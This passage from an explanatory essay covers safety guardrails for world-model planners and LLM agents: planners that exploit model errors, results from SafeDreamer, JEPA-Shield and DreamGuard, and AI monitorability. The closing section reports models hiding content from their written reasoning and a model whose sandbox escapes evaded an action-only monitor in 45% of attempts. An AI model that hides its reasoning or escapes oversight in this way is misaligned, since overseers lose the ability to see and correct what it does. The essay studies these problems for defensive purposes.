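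Suppose the cup robot has a guardrail cost of 10 for passing close to a person. Someone walks from the sofa to the middle of the room while the robot's camera is pointing the other way, so the world model wrongly predicts that they are still next to the sofa.

| Route | Goal cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the middle of the room | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
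| Around the sofa | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Behind the bookcase | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The robot takes the middle route, straight towards the person. A hard constraint would not help, because it would forbid the safe route around the sofa and allow the one through the middle. The robot may still see the person after its first step and replan. But a delay in carrying out the plan may leave too little time to stop, as Wang and colleagues point out for their robot and its hidden obstacle.

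### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

As with the learned happiness score, a planner that picks the plan with the best predictions tends to pick one whose errors are favourable.

Suppose a planner compares 800 plans, each of which would actually carry the cup past the person at a distance of 50 centimetres. The model's errors in predicting that distance are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. On average, the largest overestimate among the 800 is about 3.2 standard deviations, or 32 centimetres, so the plan that looks safest has a predicted distance of about 82 centimetres when the real distance is 50.

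A hard constraint doesn't remove this effect. If the robot must stay at least 75 centimetres away, none of the 800 plans is acceptable. A planner that checked only one of them would have a 0.6% chance of wrongly approving it. If it checks all 800, about five will appear to meet the limit, and it will choose one of those.

Real errors are correlated, because one model makes all the predictions from the same camera image. If any two plans' errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected underestimate of the risk is:

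3.2 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 3.2 to 1.6. Selection doesn't increase the error that all plans share, because that error can't make one plan look safer than another. But the shared error remains, and comparing more plans won't reveal it. If the model has misplaced the person, for example, all its predictions start from that same mistake.

Selection also does less damage when some plans really are much safer than others, because the real differences then outweigh the errors. This is usually true early in a search. Later, the planner compares plans of similar quality, so the errors have more effect on which one it picks. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues that the problem doesn't depend on a particular search method, and that a low predicted cost is not enough evidence that a plan will reach its goal.

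### When the model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, examines whether designers can avoid model exploitation altogether. It defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

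J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In the cup example, going around the sofa and going through the middle are such a pair. The definition requires only that a reversed pair exists, even if the agent never chooses the worse policy.

The main theorem concerns large sets of policies. Suppose the agent can choose a certain policy and every slight variation of it, such as turning left 51% of the time instead of 50%. Then the model either ranks all the policies exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. (The theorem leaves out cases where every policy scores the same.)

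The proof uses small changes to a policy. It compares the direction of change that improves the policy fastest in the model with the direction that improves it fastest in reality. If the two directions differ, some small change improves the policy in the model and makes it worse in reality, which gives a reversed pair. If they agree throughout the set, all policies must rank in the same order in the model and in reality. The result also holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best possible.

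Giving the robot a short list of approved policies may not solve the problem. An earlier theorem shows that, apart from special cases, every finite list of policies has an imperfect reward function that never reverses the ranking of any two. The Edinburgh and Stanford researchers show that world models have no such general guarantee.

Their counterexample has three policies: one earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one always falls in between. Every possible world model ranks these three correctly, so no model avoids reversals while still ranking imperfectly. This proves that the earlier theorem doesn't carry over to world models, but it doesn't show that short lists are dangerous. The cup robot's three routes do show that a short list can contain a reversed pair. Nobody yet knows what general conditions would make a short list safe.

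### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Small reversals may not matter, so the same paper also derives a safe planning horizon. Let ε be the largest reversal that the designers will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ measure the model's worst error in the probabilities of what happens next, from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for one that is completely wrong about some action. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the planning horizon, in steps, is at most:

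H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Horizon here means the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. If ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. A simpler, more cautious formula for the safe horizon is √(ε/δ), so planning ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

The formula is hard to apply to a real robot. δ is the model's largest error across all states and actions, which nobody can measure in a kitchen. Small errors can also make δ large. If each position of the cup counts as a separate state, a model that predicts a single position and is off by a millimetre has a δ of 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, so they don't directly cover a JEPA's continuous representations.

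They also show little about how much harm exploitation does. The reversed pair could be two routes that differ by one spilled drop, and the planner might choose neither. Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain. Experiments are needed to find out whether planners run into serious reversals.

### Longer searches, worse plans

The most direct evidence comes from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which tested world models that other groups had released. In one simulated task, Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate plans in each round. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan to see whether it worked.

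| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The plans got worse as the search went on, even though their predicted cost kept falling. The plans after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved.

Wall was one of the worst cases. Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of world model, task and search method, and found that exploitation was common but not universal. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the search had already solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or fewer, including two where it failed on none.

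The Wall results also fit the explanation that errors matter more late in a search. After 10 rounds, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs, compared with only 44% after 20 rounds.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the images. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing oversized actions. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds to 82%, so the worst figures don't show an unavoidable limit of world models. But the model's error on ordinary test data had looked normal, so a developer who relied on that check would have missed the problem.

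The model's own scores didn't reveal the bad plans either. When one plan worked and another failed, the predicted cost identified the failed plan 51% of the time on Wall, which is about chance. The failed plans only missed a goal and hurt nobody, but a guardrail cost calculated from the same predictions would have the same weakness.

### What guardrail costs have achieved

Guardrail costs can work well when the world model is good. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a predictor of safety costs to DreamerV3 and tested it on simulated robots that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. One version of the agent searches for a plan at every step. It discards plans whose predicted cost exceeds a limit and picks the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest. If too few plans qualify, it looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost instead.

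Another version trains a policy in imagination to maximise:

reward − λ × (safety cost − limit)

The weight λ rises while the predicted cost is above the limit. This addresses a weakness of fixed penalties, which a valuable enough goal can outweigh. On five tasks with camera images, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, with a 94.3% lower safety cost.

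The cost was nearly zero. Huang and colleagues note that a robot could avoid all cost by standing still, so the achievement was to finish the task safely. They also found that the results depended heavily on the size of the model's internal state and on training the model to reconstruct images. JEPAs don't reconstruct images, which may be a disadvantage here, but the experiment didn't include one.

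For JEPAs there is a more direct test. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, used LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles. In one system, a small network predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan with a predicted collision. This is close to LeCun's guardrail cost. In the researchers' own system, a separate shield checked the plans:

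1. A network translates the predicted representations into physical motion, such as the vehicle's position and the angle of its trailer.
2. The researchers compare such predictions with 1,000 recorded drives that the model has not trained on. From the errors, they calculate a margin wide enough to contain the whole real path in 95% of cases.
3. The shield keeps a plan only up to the last point from which the vehicle could still brake safely, wherever it is within the margin. After that point, the vehicle stops.

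Each system made 96 attempts at each task. An attempt was unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or folded up against its trailer.

| Task | Penalty: unsafe | Penalty: parked | Shield: unsafe | Shield: parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 29.2% | 0% | 84.4% |
| Tractor and trailer | 41.7% | 35.4% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Car, photorealistic images | 12.5% | 57.3% | 0% | 99.0% |

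The two systems differ in more than the shield, so a fairer comparison removes only the shield from the second system. Without it, 34.4% of that system's attempts with the trailer were unsafe, and it parked the trailer 60.4% of the time. The shield therefore made the vehicle safer and more likely to park, partly because it prevented crashes that would have stopped the vehicle from parking.

None of the 288 attempts was unsafe, but the true rate of unsafe attempts could still be as high as about 1%, and the obstacles in these tests didn't move. The 95% mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover all the candidate plans at once, so they have to assume the chosen plan is as predictable as the recorded drives. The planner picks that plan from hundreds of candidates, and this selection is a reason to doubt the assumption.

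### Predictive guardrails for LLM agents

Developers have also tried predictive guardrails on LLM agents that operate computers. For example, an agent trying to get software running might decide to change the computer's version of the programming language Python. The change solves the immediate problem but can break other programs. A predictive guardrail is meant to anticipate this damage before the agent acts. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) used an LLM as the world model. It described the likely consequences of each action in words and compared them with written safety rules. The researchers reported safety scores above 97.6%, though many of their tests involved deliberate attacks.

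In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where such gains come from. They tested four LLMs on office tasks and simulated household tasks. In the three test conditions, the agent had no predictions, could ask for them, or had to pass a check that could block its actions. The office figures in the table are scores out of 100 for staying within the safety rules. The household figures are the percentage of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

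| Model | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: required | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The required check improved safety for all four models in the office tasks, a better result than the paper's title suggests. In the household tasks, it helped one model a great deal, but the other three did slightly or clearly worse. Optional predictions made little consistent difference. The required check also used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

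Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately, on recorded tasks. Models with high overall accuracy were often poor at detecting danger. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, for example, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses every risk. Several models also detected far fewer risks when they had to predict more than one action ahead.

The researchers also tested whether the content of the predictions mattered, using Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so some of the apparent benefit may come from interrupting the agent rather than from foresight.

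Accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. The researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment, so the agent received the action's actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. Knowing the effect of one action didn't stop the agent from breaking a rule later.

Only part of this applies to JEPA-style agents. An LLM can read a warning and disregard it, but a planner that minimises a cost must count every predicted cost. Ignored predictions are therefore mainly a risk when a trained policy acts without the planner, or when an LLM sets the planner's goals. Both kinds of agent could be poor at detecting rare or distant dangers, though the exact figures don't carry over to JEPA-style agents because the predictors here were LLMs working in words. The selection effect is probably stronger in a JEPA planner, which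 compares thousands of candidates, while an LLM agent usually proposes a few.

The two approaches can also work together. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a small world model, similar in design to Dreamer, to monitor LLM agents. It keeps a running summary of the agent's actions and estimates the immediate danger and the risk building up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Each action can look routine by itself, but together they expose confidential data. Each check took 25 milliseconds, far less than with a guardrail that has to generate text. In a live test the agents kept 90.4% of their usefulness but had a safety rate of 72.9%, so the guardrail was far from reliable.

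### Remedies and what they cost

Tian and colleagues compared several fixes on the Wall task. Each figure is for one search, without replanning.

| Change | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five predictors disagree | 61% |
| Check the actions against the predicted states | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

A common way to account for uncertainty is to train several predictors and penalise plans for which their predictions differ. This takes more computation, and predictors trained on the same data can make the same mistake and so show no disagreement. Byrnes's worry that such penalties would limit an inventive agent also applies here.

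Shorter planning horizons leave less time for errors to build up, but the planner can miss dangers that come later. The SafeDreamer experiments included a planner that used a perfect simulator instead of a learned model. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it planned only a short way ahead and had no estimate of later safety costs. A critic can supply that estimate, but it is also a learned predictor and can be wrong.

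Frequent replanning, which lets a robot recover from a wrong prediction, raised success from 64% to 70% in a task with a robot arm and a cube. Each replan requires another search, which took V-JEPA 2's planner 16 seconds per movement. Replanning also can't undo harm, such as when the first step knocks hot tea over someone.

Of the remedies tested, checking actions against predicted states added the least planning time, at most 3.1%. A small network estimates what movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states show a small one, the planner adds a penalty. The check brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost a solution, and it still relies on the world model's own representations.

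A safety check is most valuable if it fails for different reasons from the world model. Suppose each misses one hazard in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. If they share a camera and a representation, they may miss the same hazards, and one in 100 would then get past both. Wang and colleagues warn about such shared failures in systems where one model both predicts the future and evaluates it.

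Engineers have long used safety filters that change a proposed action only as much as safety requires. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) notes that these filters usually need a known description of the state, known rules for how it changes and a hand-written definition of failure. For the cup robot, a bumper and a speed limit would meet those requirements and would work even if the world model had lost track of the person. A company that wants its AI agent to avoid misleading customers has no comparable safeguard.

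### Reading a plan that has no words

People could also inspect a plan before the agent carries it out. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. LLM agents have been easier to monitor because they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language. A V-JEPA 2 plan, by contrast, is a series of states with about 360,000 numbers each.

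The LLMs' advantage is shrinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning revealed. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that this reasoning would become harder to monitor as models improve. Better pretraining helps models solve problems without writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write.

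AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend in tests of new models before their release. The Chinese news site ifeng gives the main figures:

- GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
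- In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The researchers had turned off the model's safeguards, and the 45% leaves out the runs in which it refused to try.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. Written reasoning is still useful, but it is a less secure advantage of LLMs than it was a year ago.

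Researchers can make latent plans partly readable. JEPA-Shield translates them into physical motion, so a person can see the vehicle's predicted path on a map and how uncertain that prediction is. The planner uses the predicted states to choose its actions, so the translation has one advantage over an LLM's written reasoning, which may have had little to do with the LLM's decision.

But an accurate translation of a wrong prediction is still wrong. Tian and colleagues found that almost all the failed plans on Wall and Cube ended in predicted states that resembled real ones. Shown as pictures, those states would probably look like realistic images of the agent at its goal. Inspecting the plan can therefore reveal only harm that the model has predicted.

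A translation also covers only what its developers trained it to show. A network that outputs the distance to obstacles wouldn't reveal that a plan depends on misleading a customer, whereas an LLM's reasoning might.
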